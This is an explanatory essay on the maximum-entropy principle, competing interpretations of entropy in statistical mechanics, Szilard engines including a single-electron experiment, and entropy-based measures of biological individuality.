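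Mr. A and Mr. B assign different probabilities to the same die, and both have reasoned correctly from what they know. But the frequencies it produces depend on its shape and how it is thrown, not on either man. The maximum-entropy principle gives the best guess about those frequencies from limited information, and more throws can show that the guess was poor.

### The argument from consistency

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to justify the principle without relying on frequencies or on any intuition about what entropy measures. They asked what a sensible method of inference would have to do when there is more than one way to use the same information, and stated four requirements:

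- The method should give a single answer.
- The answer should not change if we describe the possibilities in different coordinates.
- If we have separate information about two independent systems, it should not matter whether we treat them separately or together.
- If the possibilities fall into separate groups, it should not matter whether we treat the information about each group within that group or as part of the whole.

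They argued that when the information consists of expected values, only one method meets all four. It replaces an existing distribution p with the distribution q that has the smallest relative entropy, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), among those that fit the information. Relative entropy measures how far q departs from p. When p is uniform, minimising it is the same as maximising the entropy of q.

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1995) argued in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* that such proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that a family of rules satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. Each maximises one of the Rényi entropies, which are alternatives to Shannon's formula.

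The alternatives give different answers. One member of the family, the Rényi entropy of order 2, is largest when Σ pᵢ² is smallest. For the die with an average of 4.5, maximising it gives a six a probability of 0.310 instead of 0.347, and a one a probability of 0.024 instead of 0.054. Two people with the same information could therefore assign different probabilities if they maximise different entropies.

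Whether the requirement about independent systems singles out Shannon's entropy depends on how we read it. Suppose we know the averages of two dice and nothing about any connection between them. Maximising Shannon's entropy for the pair makes the dice independent, while maximising the Rényi entropy of order 2 makes them correlated. This seems a good reason to prefer Shannon's entropy if the requirement covers systems with no known connection, but not if it covers only systems known to be independent. If we know the dice are independent, we can impose that from the start, and the Rényi rule will then treat each die consistently. Later defenders of the principle argued that the requirement, applied to independent systems generally, does single out Shannon's formula. If they are wrong, observers can still agree by adopting the same formula, but consistency alone doesn't require them to adopt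 it.

### A conflict with conditioning?

Bayesians normally learn by conditioning, which means they keep the possibilities that fit an observation and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities one might have after the observation, weighted by how likely each possible observation is. For example, if every possible weather report would make you less confident of rain, you should already be less confident.

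Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy breaks this rule. With no information about a die, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/6, so faces 3 and 4 together have a probability of 1/3. If we then learn that the expected number of spots is 2.5 or 4.5, the probability of a 3 or a 4 falls to 0.28. It falls for every other expected value too, except 3.5. Before we learn the value, the average of these possible probabilities can equal 1/3 only if we are already certain that the value will be 3.5. But someone who knows nothing about a die should not be certain that it has no bias towards high or low numbers.

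Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency and that the results agree with Bayes' equation. A common form of the defence is that "the expected value is 4.5" restricts which distribution we may adopt and is not an event, so it has no prior probability and we cannot condition on it. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves open how to apply the principle to an observation such as 1,000 throws that average 4.5, which is an event and does have a prior probability.

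In 1981, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen posed a similar problem. Private Judy Benjamin is lost in territory that belongs half to the Red army and half to the Blue. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second company area of equal size, so she gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Then an officer tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. The message seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red or Blue territory, so most people expect the probability of Blue to stay at 1/2.

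Minimising relative entropy gives a different answer. Let r be the new probability of Red. The message splits r into ¾r and ¼r, and nothing separates the two Blue areas, so the relative entropy is

¾r log(3r) + ¼r log r + (1−r) log(2(1−r))

The relative entropy is smallest when r/(1−r) = 2/3^(3/4) = 0.877, where r is the probability of Red. The probability of Red falls to 0.467, and the probability of Blue rises to 0.533. An uneven split within Red departs from Judy's starting distribution, and putting less probability on Red reduces that departure. Any uneven odds within Red would have the same effect, so she could have known before the message arrived that the probability of Blue was likely to rise.

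An extreme case makes the result less strange. If Judy learns that she is certainly not in Red's second company area, three equally probable areas remain, two of them Blue. Ordinary conditioning then gives Blue a probability of 2/3. As the odds rise from even to certain, maximum entropy moves Blue smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for all uncertain odds has to explain why it should jump to 2/3 when the odds become certain. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* argues that opponents of the result misapply assumptions about independence.

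Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, offers another defence, that Judy charitably assumes the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. This seems to explain when the answer is right better than why everyone should accept it. If Judy knows that the officer would have sent a message like this wherever she was, she has good reason to keep Blue at 1/2. Another soldier who hears the same words but knows less about the officer may reasonably reach a different probability. This is consistent with Jaynes's requirement, because the message is only part of each soldier's information and the rest differs.

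### Turning an average into a constraint

In Jaynes's die problem, the reported average of 4.5 came from past throws, but the calculation used it as the expected value of a future throw. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, pointed out that equating an observed average with an expected value is an extra rule, and that constraints can be built from data in other ways. He found Jaynes's justification for the usual rule unsatisfactory. He also argued that the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning.

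The usual rule gives absurd results for small samples. Suppose we throw a die once and get a six. The average is 6, and only one distribution has an expected value of 6, so under the rule the next throw is certain to be a six. After two throws, a 4 and a 5, the rule gives the six faces the same probabilities as after a million throws with the same average.

Conditioning avoids this, but it needs a prior distribution over sequences of throws, and the obvious choice, giving every sequence equal probability, doesn't work. It makes the throws independent, so we can never learn from them that the die is loaded. If we learn that 1,000 throws averaged 4.5, a throw picked at random from those 1,000 has a probability of roughly 0.35 of being a six, much as Jaynes calculated, but the next throw still has a probability of 1/6. A comment on *The zen of maxent as a generalization of Bayes updates*, a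 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about coins.

To learn about the next throw, we need a prior that allows the die to have an unknown bias. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, shows that Jaynes's method approximates ordinary Bayesian models of this kind. One assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the throws does not matter. Another assumes that a statistic such as the average contains all the information in past throws that is relevant to the next. With a large sample, the second model gives nearly the same probabilities as Jaynes's rule. With one or two throws, the prior still matters, so a single six does not make another six certain.

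This is a good answer to the absurd cases, but it also shows that the usual rule depends on the average capturing everything important about the past throws. It doesn't if someone has filed the die so that it rarely lands on 3 or 4. An observer who suspects filing should want to see all six counts. Another who trusts the average will assign different probabilities. They disagree about how dice become biased, which the maximum-entropy principle does not address.

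### How many possibilities are there?

If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1, the principle gives every possibility the same probability. So the probabilities depend on what we count as one possibility.

Suppose that an ant is resting in the nest, nursing larvae in the nest or foraging outside, and that three ecologists assign probabilities before observing any ants. The first distinguishes only between inside and outside. He gives each a probability of 1/2, so the ant's location has an entropy of 1 bit. The second distinguishes all three activities and gives each a probability of 1/3. For her, the ant has a 1/3 probability of being outside, and its location has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The third divides foraging into searching for food and carrying it home. He gives each of the four activities a probability of 1/4, which brings the probability of "outside" back to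 1/2.

Even if the first ecologist learns from the second that ants do two things in the nest, he learns nothing about how much time they spend there, and he could equally divide up what they do outside. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Williamson and Landes (2013) explicitly tie the principle to language. They hold that our beliefs should fit the evidence and otherwise not favour any of the basic propositions that we can express. On this view, ecologists with different vocabularies can follow the same rule and get different answers.

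A similar dispute can arise even when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Suppose a three-sided die, marked 1, 2 and 3, has an expected value of 2. Maximum entropy gives each side a probability of 1/3. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, preferred 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. We can get their answer by spreading our uncertainty evenly over the possible biases of the die instead of over its sides. An expected value of 2 means that sides 1 and 3 have the same probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If all those values are equally likely, their average is 1/4, which leaves 1/2 for side 2. *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle* argues in reply that results from information theory give the equal probabilities a stronger objective basis. Jaynes's count of sequences favours the equal probabilities only because it gives every sequence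 the same weight, and someone who starts with the biases gives equal weight to those instead.

The problem is unavoidable for continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a spherical cell has a diameter between 0 and 20 micrometres. We can describe the cell's size by its diameter or its volume. If we spread the probability evenly over diameters, the chance that the cell is less than 10 micrometres across is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over volumes, the chance is 1/8, because halving the diameter divides the volume by eight.

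Jaynes saw that the usual entropy integral changes when we switch from one description to the other. He replaced it with

H = −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

Here m(x) is a background measure of how densely the possibilities are packed around each value of x. If we convert m along with p when we switch from diameters to volumes, H stays the same and so does the answer. But someone has to supply m, and with no other information, the maximum-entropy distribution is proportional to m. Jaynes conceded that m therefore describes "complete ignorance", and that the principle could not be a full solution until somebody found a way to determine m.

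He proposed to find it by asking which changes to a problem leave our knowledge the same. Two observers, for example, might want to estimate the rate of some event while knowing nothing about its time scale. Their watches run at different speeds, so they use different numbers for the same rate. Since they are equally ignorant, they must use the same form of distribution, and only a density proportional to 1/rate has the same form for both watches. This makes a rate between 1 and 10 an hour as likely as one between 10 and 100.

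This works well when the problem has a clear symmetry, but people have to agree on the symmetry first. For a gas, a strong candidate for m is ordinary volume in the space of positions and momenta, because the laws of motion preserve it. As the microstates in a region evolve, the region changes shape but keeps its volume. Nobody has found a comparable law for the states of an ant colony.

### What two observers would have to share

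If two observers agree on the states, the background measure, the formula for entropy and the constraints, the calculation has at most one answer. If two different distributions tied for the highest entropy, their average would also fit the constraints and have higher entropy than either. Jaynes therefore succeeded in making the inference impersonal, in the sense that the result does not depend on the observers' temperaments or hopes.

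Two ecologists using the principle to assign probabilities to the present states of an ant colony could settle some of their differences by sharing field notes. If they disagree about how often ants forage, they can watch for longer, and the observed frequencies will gradually matter more than their initial assumptions. But they cannot determine by watching longer whether searching and carrying are one state or two. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by setting a system's states at random, so that a uniform distribution describes her procedure rather than her ignorance, but she still has to decide which states to set.

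## Can entropy be read as a property of the system instead?

Under Jaynes's maximum-entropy principle, an observer assigns probabilities to microstates she cannot see, so the resulting entropy partly describes her knowledge. Many physicists object that a gas spreads through a box in the same way whoever is watching, and have looked for a definition that refers only to the gas. Some use the volume of the macrostate the gas is in, and others use how often a system visits each of its states. A third group accepts that beliefs matter but argues that the laws of motion can bring different beliefs into agreement. All three approaches reduce the role of the observer's opinions, but have been less successful at removing the choice of variables.

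### If we knew every molecule

Suppose a physicist learned the position and velocity of every molecule in a cup of tea. On the epistemic reading, she would have no uncertainty left, so for her the tea's entropy would be zero. Yet the tea would still be hot and would cool at the same rate as before.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote a book about this problem at Princeton between 1952 and 1954. *Entropy in Statistical Mechanics* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, recounts the book's history. Carnap thought entropy describes a gas as objectively as temperature does, and that a microstate must therefore have the same entropy as the macrostate it belongs to. Wolfgang Pauli and John von Neumann thought a single microstate has zero entropy. Pauli feared the book would add to the confusion in the field, and Carnap gave up on publishing it. It came out in 1977, after his death.

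In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Sheldon Goldstein, Joel Lebowitz, Roderich Tumulka and Nino Zanghì give the same answer as Carnap. They note that a classical gas always has a definite microstate X, even if nobody knows it, but does not have a probability distribution in the same sense. They therefore use Boltzmann's k log W, where W is the volume of the macrostate that contains X. Learning X would tell a physicist exactly where in that macrostate the system is, but it would not change the macrostate's volume, so the entropy would stay the same.

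This entropy tends to rise because macrostates differ enormously in size. When a mole of gas gets twice as much room, the volume of its macrostate doubles once for every molecule, growing by a factor of about 10 to the power of 1.8 × 10²³ in total. As all the microstates in one macrostate evolve, the laws of motion preserve their total volume. The smaller macrostates with the same energy usually have far less volume than this, even combined, so only a tiny fraction of the microstates can end up in them. For nearly every starting microstate, the entropy will therefore be the same or higher later.

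"Nearly every" is a statement about volume, which Goldstein and colleagues distinguish from a probability. They compare it to the digits of π, which look random although they are fixed and could not have come out differently. Most numbers between 3 and 4 have digits that look random too, so they call this behaviour typical, and they think we should expect typical behaviour from a gas for the same reason. Typicality also depends less than probability does on exactly how we measure volume, since whatever nearly all microstates do under one measure, nearly all do under any measure that is not too different.

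The same reasoning implies that entropy was also higher in the past, which is false. Goldstein and colleagues therefore assume that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, and suggest that this may be a law of physics. On their account, entropy has risen ever since because of how matter was arranged at the Big Bang, and talking about an observer's knowledge obscures this cause.

Their case is at least as strong in quantum mechanics. If an isolated quantum system is in a pure state, knowing that state leaves nothing more to know about the system, and the quantum version of Gibbs's entropy stays at zero. Such a system still settles into thermal equilibrium, as an experiment has confirmed for one with only six degrees of freedom, so its approach to equilibrium cannot be an increase in anyone's ignorance.

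### Heat flow without observers

Physicists usually explain why heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones by saying that total entropy would fall if it flowed the other way. Goldstein and colleagues argue that this explanation fails if entropy describes somebody's beliefs. Heat flowed from hot to cold before humans existed, and it does so now in distant stars. Observers can also disagree or miscalculate without changing which way heat flows. A defender of the belief view might reply that only a rational observer's beliefs count, but then entropy would no longer depend on what anybody actually believes.

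They also describe a case where ignorance leads to the wrong value for a change in entropy. Somebody has left a battery-powered heater in a sealed room, and we cannot tell if it is running. Suppose it is a 50-watt heater. If it is on, it releases 30 kilojoules in ten minutes, which raises the entropy of a room at 300 kelvin by about 100 joules per kelvin. If it is off, the entropy does not change. Someone who gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and uses Gibbs's formula will get an increase of about 50 joules per kelvin, plus k log 2 for her uncertainty about the switch. The room's thermodynamic entropy has not risen by that amount in either case.

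These examples refute the claim that entropy is whatever an observer's beliefs make it, but Jaynes did not claim this. His 1965 paper equated Gibbs's entropy with experimentally measured entropy only when the probability distribution is the one Gibbs used for a body in equilibrium, with the measured energy. A distribution that gives equal weight to a warm room and a cool one does not meet this condition. On his account, the observer would have to read the thermometer before she could state the room's thermodynamic entropy.

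Jaynes's explanation of the second law doesn't depend on belief either. Suppose an experimenter sets the macrovariables of a gas, which leaves its microstate somewhere in a region of volume W₀. She then moves a piston without letting heat in or out. The laws of motion carry the region to a new one of the same volume. If the experiment reproducibly gives the same final macrovariables, the new region must fit inside the region of all microstates with those values. The volume of that region, W′, therefore cannot be less than W₀, so the entropy, k log W, cannot fall.

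Jaynes and Goldstein and colleagues both rely on the fact that motion preserves the volume of a set of microstates. Jaynes's argument is about what happens every time, while Goldstein and colleagues' is about what happens to nearly every microstate. Both arguments apply to a star that nobody has seen, because the volume of microstates with a given temperature and density in each layer is the same whether or not an astronomer calculates it. Ignorance therefore does not explain heat flow, even though Jaynes was willing to describe W as a measure of ignorance. This does not show that W is independent of the macrovariables, since two astronomers could describe the same star by different variables and assign it different entropies. Heat would flow from its core to its surface on both descriptions.

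### What fixes the macrostates?

Goldstein and colleagues divide microstates into macrostates by choosing several macrovariables and a resolution for each. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate if all their values agree at the chosen resolutions. Different physicists may choose differently, so Goldstein and colleagues accept that entropy is partly "anthropomorphic", a word Jaynes took from the physicist Eugene Wigner. The philosopher David Wallace complained that this makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective too. Goldstein and colleagues reply that it gives an objective answer to a question that happens to interest humans, and that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows.

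That is true of the resolution. If a physicist measured pressure a million times more finely, the volume of a macrostate might shrink by a factor of a million, which would lower its entropy by 14k. That is negligible next to the entropy of a mole of argon at room temperature, which is about 10²⁵k. But the choice of variables can matter even in a large system, because adding one can change the entropy by an amount proportional to the number of molecules. In Jaynes's example with two kinds of argon, the difference was 11.5 joules per kelvin, or 8 × 10²³k, and it would double with twice as much gas.

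Jauch and Baron (1972), in *Entropy, Information and Szilard's Paradox*, consider a red liquid stirred into a blue one until the mixture looks purple. To calculate a statistical entropy, we divide the vessel into cells and record the colour in each. The entropy has risen if the cells are much larger than the remaining patches of pure red and blue, but it has stayed the same if the cells are much smaller. Jauch and Baron conclude that any statistical treatment needs a more or less arbitrary model, and they regard this flexibility as useful.

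*Entropy in Statistical Mechanics* questions whether macrostates are always well defined, even in principle. Engineers describe a candle flame by its temperature, pressure and chemical concentrations at every point, so finding its macrostate would require calculating those temperatures from the positions and velocities of the molecules. But temperature has a clear meaning only where the molecules have settled into a particular distribution of speeds. In a flame, their rotation and vibration may correspond to different temperatures, and some regions may have no temperature at all. The preprint also notes that an unlit candle in a sealed room has far less entropy than its combustion products would have, yet it can stay unlit indefinitely, so comparing the sizes of macrostates does not tell us how fast a system will move between them.

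We could replace temperature with the energy and the number of molecules in each small region, which are meaningful even where temperature is not. Goldstein and colleagues also allow macrostates with blurred edges, so that a microstate can belong to one macrostate more than to another. Both changes give us more ways to divide up the microstates, but we still have to choose one.

The laws of motion do limit which choices of macrovariables are useful. Goldstein and colleagues consider the special case in which every microstate in one macrostate evolves into the same later macrostate. The present macrovariables then determine the future ones, and entropy cannot fall. The density and temperature of a gas come close to this. The average positions of two randomly chosen groups of its molecules would do much worse. A physicist can therefore test whether the present values of a set of variables predict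 their later values, and the result doesn't depend on her opinion. However, more than one set may pass, and a set that works for one experiment may leave out something that matters in another, as "argon" did before anyone could separate its two kinds.

### Counting how often things happen

Frequentists keep the probabilities in Gibbs's formula but need to interpret them as frequencies of something real. One version uses repeated preparations. If an experimenter fills a box many times, p(x) is the fraction of those fillings that end up near microstate x.

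Nobody can check such a distribution in detail. A thousand fillings provide a thousand points in a space with about 10²³ dimensions, which Goldstein and colleagues consider too few to show that the gas follows Gibbs's distribution and not some other. They also adapt the heater example so that a machine in the room tosses a coin to decide whether to switch on the heater. Over many repetitions the room ends up warm half the time, and Gibbs's formula again gives a value that no individual room has, though this time the cause isn't anyone's ignorance. A frequentist can fix this by separating the warm rooms from the cool ones before calculating, but to do so she must first choose macrostates.

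The other version follows one system through time. The mathematical physicist David Lavis defines the probability of a macrostate as the fraction of time the system spends in it over the long run. He keeps Boltzmann's entropy for the individual system, and considers the system's behaviour thermodynamic to the extent that this entropy stays close to its maximum most of the time. A system is ergodic, roughly, if its path is not confined to one part of the microstates with its energy. For almost every starting point, the fraction of time an ergodic system spends in a region equals that region's share of the volume. For other systems, Lavis divides the microstates into parts that a path never leaves and takes the averages within each part.

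This makes the probabilities facts about one system, with no imaginary copies, but it needs an extremely long run. If we again record only which half of a box each of 100 molecules is in, just one of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible arrangements has them all on the left. If the molecules rearranged at random every nanosecond, we would expect to wait 40 trillion years to see it once. A chemist who watches for an hour sees a negligible sample of the possible arrangements, and a real box will not last long enough to pass through the rest. The true long-run fractions may also differ from anything she could observe. For example, an idealised magnet at low temperature can have most of its atoms pointing up or most pointing down. Over an unlimited time it might spend half its time in each condition, but she may only ever see one of them.

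The problem is worse for anything that ages. An ant colony grows and dies, and never returns to most of its earlier states, so we could only imagine an unlimited run for that colony.

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold objects to frequentism on other grounds in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics* (2012). If we define the probability of heads as the frequency that an endless series of tosses would approach, we need a reason to think it would approach anything. The usual reason is the law of large numbers, but the law doesn't rule out series in which the frequency never settles or settles on the wrong value. It implies only that such series have a probability of zero, so it uses a kind of probability that is not a frequency. Myrvold regards frequencies as evidence about chances, and often the best evidence, but he does not think chances are frequencies.

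Some philosophers have looked for objective chances that need no endless series. David Lewis proposed that chances are the probabilities in the best summary of everything that ever happens, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with informativeness. Barry Loewer applied this to statistical mechanics. Frigg (2008), in *Chance in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, raised two objections and concluded that Loewer could meet them only by reading the probabilities epistemically. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, presented their own theory of this type and argued that its chances are objective even though the laws of motion are deterministic. Such theories avoid the endless series, but how simple a summary is depends on the vocabulary it is written in, so here too someone has to choose the variables.

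### How different beliefs can come to agree

Myrvold thinks that neither a purely epistemic nor a purely physical account of these probabilities can succeed. Against the epistemic account, he points out that being equally unsure about two outcomes is different from knowing that they have equal chances. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias and consider every bias equally likely. We should then give heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2, as would someone who knows the coin is fair. But we should give two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, while that person would give it 1/4. If we ignore this difference, we will seem to have learned how the coin behaves from our ignorance of it.

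His alternative uses an old idea that Henri Poincaré, among others, applied to games of chance. Suppose a wheel has 40 equal sectors, alternately red and black. One gambler expects the next spin to carry the wheel through 10 turns, give or take 1. Another expects 14, give or take 2. They disagree about how far the wheel will turn, but both should give red a probability of almost exactly 1/2, because each gambler's uncertainty covers dozens of red and black sectors and neighbouring sectors are almost equally probable.

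Myrvold calls the resulting probability an epistemic chance. It partly concerns belief, because the argument applies only to people with limited information. If a third gambler could predict the stopping point to within about a hundredth of a turn, she could sometimes be 79 percent sure of the colour. The chance is also partly physical, because the gamblers would not come to agree if the wheel had two large sectors or turned very slowly.

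Myrvold argues that gases work in a similar way. Two physicists may assign different probabilities to a gas's initial microstate. If neither favours some microstates much more than very similar ones, and the gas has the right kind of dynamics, their probabilities for the outcome of any feasible measurement will be nearly the same once the gas has settled. Both physicists can then use Gibbs's equilibrium distribution as a convenient substitute for their evolved beliefs, and neither has to accept it as a description of the microstate. Myrvold doesn't need Jaynes's rule that the same information always leads to the same probabilities. He also doesn't need a special assumption about the early universe to avoid concluding that the gas was already in equilibrium an hour ago, because the substitute is only for predicting what comes next.

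However, the laws of motion cannot remove every difference between the two physicists' distributions. Different initial distributions lead to different later ones, so a sufficiently detailed measurement could still tell them apart. The spin echo, an experiment that Jaynes discussed, shows how this can matter. A radio pulse sets the atomic nuclei in a sample turning in step. Because they turn at slightly different rates, they gradually fall out of step and the sample's overall magnetisation disappears. A second pulse then works like telling runners on a track to turn around. The fastest runners have the furthest to come back, so all the runners reach the starting line together. In the same way, the nuclei come back into step and the magnetisation returns.

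A physicist who knew only that the magnetisation was zero would not expect it to return, while one who knew about the first pulse could predict when it would. Their beliefs do not converge, because the second pulse turns a microscopic difference into one that anybody can measure. Epistemic chances therefore depend on which measurements and interventions are feasible. As those change, a probability that all reasonable people once agreed on may cease to exist.

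### Heat and work depend on what we can do

James Clerk Maxwell thought that thermodynamics itself depends on which interventions are feasible, as Myrvold explains in a later chapter with the same main title, *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics* (2014). Clausius defined changes in entropy by heat, so we have to know how much of the energy entering a body is heat and how much is work. Maxwell thought this depends on our abilities as well as on the process. He counted energy as work if we can follow and direct its motion, as when a piston pushes on a gas, and as heat if it is in molecular motions that we can't follow or direct.

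Maxwell imagined a being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that could track and steer single molecules. All energy would be available to the demon in the same way, so it would have no use for entropy or the distinction between heat and work. Myrvold concludes that, on Maxwell's view, the entropy change in a process is not intrinsic to the process. He adds that the distinction between heat and work rarely causes difficulty because molecules are so much smaller than the things people normally handle.

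Jaynes came close to Maxwell's view when he wrote in 1965 that the same volume W measures both an experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and her control over it. But his derivation of the second law uses only her control, with W₀ describing how well she can reproduce the starting state. If she learned the exact microstate in one run but still could not choose it, the next run would start somewhere else in the same region, and her knowledge would not let her reproducibly lower the entropy.

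Her knowledge would matter if some device could act on it before the microstate changed. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined a very simple device of this kind. A box at temperature T contains one molecule. Someone slides a wall into the middle, finds out which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the wall towards the empty side. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so as its space grows from V/2 to V it does work

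∫ (kT/V) dV = kT log 2

The molecule absorbs an equal amount of energy from its surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for one bit of information about where the molecule was.

Szilard was responding to Marian Smoluchowski, who had suggested that a machine might permanently evade the second law if an intelligent being operated it. Jauch and Baron point out that no conscious observer is necessary, and that Szilard himself said a simple inanimate device could do the same job. They also deny that the engine shows that Shannon's information and thermodynamic entropy are the same. Aydin, Sisman and Kosloff (2020), in *Landauer’s Principle in a Quantum Szilard Engine without Maxwell’s Demon*, propose a quantum version in which nothing has to detect which side the particle is on, although erasure still dissipates heat.

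### An engine with one electron

Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, built a working engine of this kind. Two tiny metal islands take the place of the two halves of the box, and one extra electron takes the place of the molecule. The electron can tunnel between the islands. A voltage controls the electron's energy on each island, and a sensitive detector registers which island it is on. Koski and colleagues kept the apparatus at about 0.1 kelvin, where kT log 2 is about 10⁻²⁴ joules.

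A cycle has three steps:

1. The voltage makes both islands equally favourable, so the electron is equally likely to be on either. The detector records which one it is on, which provides one bit.
2. The voltage changes quickly to lower the energy of that island relative to the other. This traps the electron and releases some energy as work.
3. The voltage slowly returns to its starting value, which takes work. As the energies of the islands approach each other, the electron begins to hop again, and the heat it absorbs from the metal supplies part of the energy. In an ideal cycle, the return takes kT log 2 less work than the second step released.

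Over 2,944 cycles, the engine delivered an average of 0.75 kT log 2 of work per cycle. In cycles where the feedback succeeded, the average was about 0.9 kT log 2, short of the ideal because the return was not perfectly slow. In the other cycles, the voltage raised the electron's energy instead of lowering it, which can happen if the detector gives a wrong reading or the electron hops during the roughly 15 milliseconds before the voltage responds. Koski and colleagues calculate that without any measurement, half the cycles would fail and the engine would consume an average of 1.55 kT log 2 per cycle. Those figures imply that a failed cycle consumed about 4 kT log 2 and that roughly 3 cycles in 100 failed.

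The second law holds if resetting the detector's memory takes at least as much energy as the engine gains, as Landauer's principle requires. Koski and colleagues did not measure the energy used in resetting. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a 2024 review, reports other experiments that tested the principle. In one, the heat from erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny particle levelled off at the predicted minimum. The principle still has critics, and *Thermodynamical versus Logical Irreversibility* presents an objection to it.

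The engine is evidence against the view that an observer's beliefs affect the work. No person had to know where the electron was, and a cycle with a wrong record lost energy regardless of what anyone believed. If a defender of the epistemic reading calls the detector the observer, then "knowledge" means a physical record that matches the electron's position and controls a voltage, which is already close to Maxwell's view. His view fits the results best because hopping that is merely heat to someone without the detector becomes a source of work for someone who has it and can connect it to the voltage.

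The frequentist reading also fits this experiment well, because the electron hops often enough for its probabilities to be measured as frequencies. Koski and colleagues also ran the slow return on its own, without feedback, starting with the electron on a known island. The slower they went, the closer the average heat absorbed came to kT log 2. They describe this as a direct measurement of the entropy of a two-state system. The entropy of the electron's position is hard to describe as the size of the macrostate it occupies, because at any moment the electron is on one island or the other. But Goldstein and colleagues designed their definition for large systems, and it applies easily to the metal, which loses nearly k log 2 of entropy in a successful cycle.

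### Comparing the readings

The readings differ most on whether entropy depends on an observer's information. In all of them, someone has to choose the variables, although the laws of motion make some choices much more useful than others.

| Reading of entropy | Does it depend on the observer's information? | Does it depend on the variables the observer chooses? | Does it depend on what the observer can control? |
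|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, with maximum entropy | Yes, but two people with the same information should agree | Yes | Yes, when W stands for control over the microstate |
| Physical: the volume of the macrostate | No | Yes, although the resolution hardly matters in large systems | No, unless she chooses her variables by what she can control |
| Frequentist: repeated preparations | No | Yes, in deciding which runs to group together | Yes, because the frequencies depend on how she prepares the system |
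| Frequentist: fractions of time | No | Yes, in deciding which states to count | Only if she changes how the system moves, for example by removing a wall |
| Epistemic chances | Only if she has unusually detailed information | Yes, through the measurements she considers | Yes, because a new intervention can reveal hidden differences |
| Relative to available means | Only if she or a device can act on it | Yes, through what she can track and direct | Yes |

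## How is individuality measured with entropy?

To calculate an ant colony's individuality, an ecologist has to choose variables, as a physicist does for a gas, and divide them into the system and its environment. The measures that Krakauer and colleagues propose then describe how well she can predict the system's next state from its present state, its environment, or both.

### A system and its environment

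Suppose the ecologist records only whether a colony is active or quiet and whether the ground around its nest is warm or cold. S and E are the present states of the colony and the ground, and S' and E' are their next states.

The transition mechanism consists of two tables. The first, φ(e,s;s'), gives the probability that a colony in state s, on ground in state e, will next be in state s'. An active colony might have a 0.9 probability of staying active on warm ground but only 0.3 on cold ground. The second table, ψ(s,e;e'), does the same for the ground, which the ants can affect by building a mound that catches the sun. The colony and the ground change at the same moment, and the next state of each depends only on the present states of both.

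The tables show what follows each combination of states but not how common each combination is. The ecologist also needs a starting distribution, μ(s,e), which gives the probability of each of the four combinations. She multiplies μ(s,e) by φ(e,s;s') to get the probability that each combination occurs and is followed by each next state of the colony, and she can calculate all the entropies from these probabilities. As with the caller's fair and biased coins, the same mechanism can produce different amounts of mutual information when the starting probabilities differ.

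### Two ways to divide a prediction

The system and environment together provide this much information about the system's next state:

I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E)

To divide it between them, we can look at the system first. Subtracting H(S'|S) and adding it back gives

I(S';S,E) = [H(S') − H(S'|S)] + [H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E)] = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

The first term is organismal individuality, A*, the information that the system's present state carries about its next one. The second is environmental determination, nC, which is what the environment adds. If we look at the environment first, the same steps give

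I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

The last term here is colonial individuality, A, the information that the system adds once we know the environment. Since both lines divide the same total,

A* + nC = A + I(S';E)

The order matters when the system and the environment carry the same information. If an animal's body clock keeps perfect time with the sun, we can predict from either one whether the animal will be awake in an hour. A* includes all of that shared information. A is zero because the clock adds nothing once we know where the sun is, and nC is zero because the sun adds nothing once we know the clock. Krakauer and colleagues call a system with an nC of zero informationally closed. It may still respond to its surroundings, as long as its own state already predicts their influence. In a 2014 preprint with the same title as their later paper, Krakauer and colleagues also show that a closed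 system's past states don't help predict its next state once we know its present one.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose a colony always switches between active and quiet on warm ground and never switches on cold ground, and all four combinations of state and temperature are equally likely. Someone who knows only the colony's current state, or only the temperature, can do no better than chance at predicting its next state, but someone who knows both can predict it with certainty. A* is then zero, while A and nC are both 1 bit.

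### Organisms, colonies and tornadoes

Krakauer and colleagues intend each measure to detect a different kind of individual. A high A* should pick out organisms, which carry a lot of information of their own, including what they have inherited or learned about their surroundings. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, Krakauer describes A* as a lens for seeing humans, mammals and birds. A high A should pick out systems that persist through constant interaction with their surroundings, such as an ant colony or a spiderweb. A high nC marks a pattern that the environment sustains. Krakauer's example is a tornado, which falls apart when the temperature and moisture change, and he thinks the first life on Earth was probably similar.

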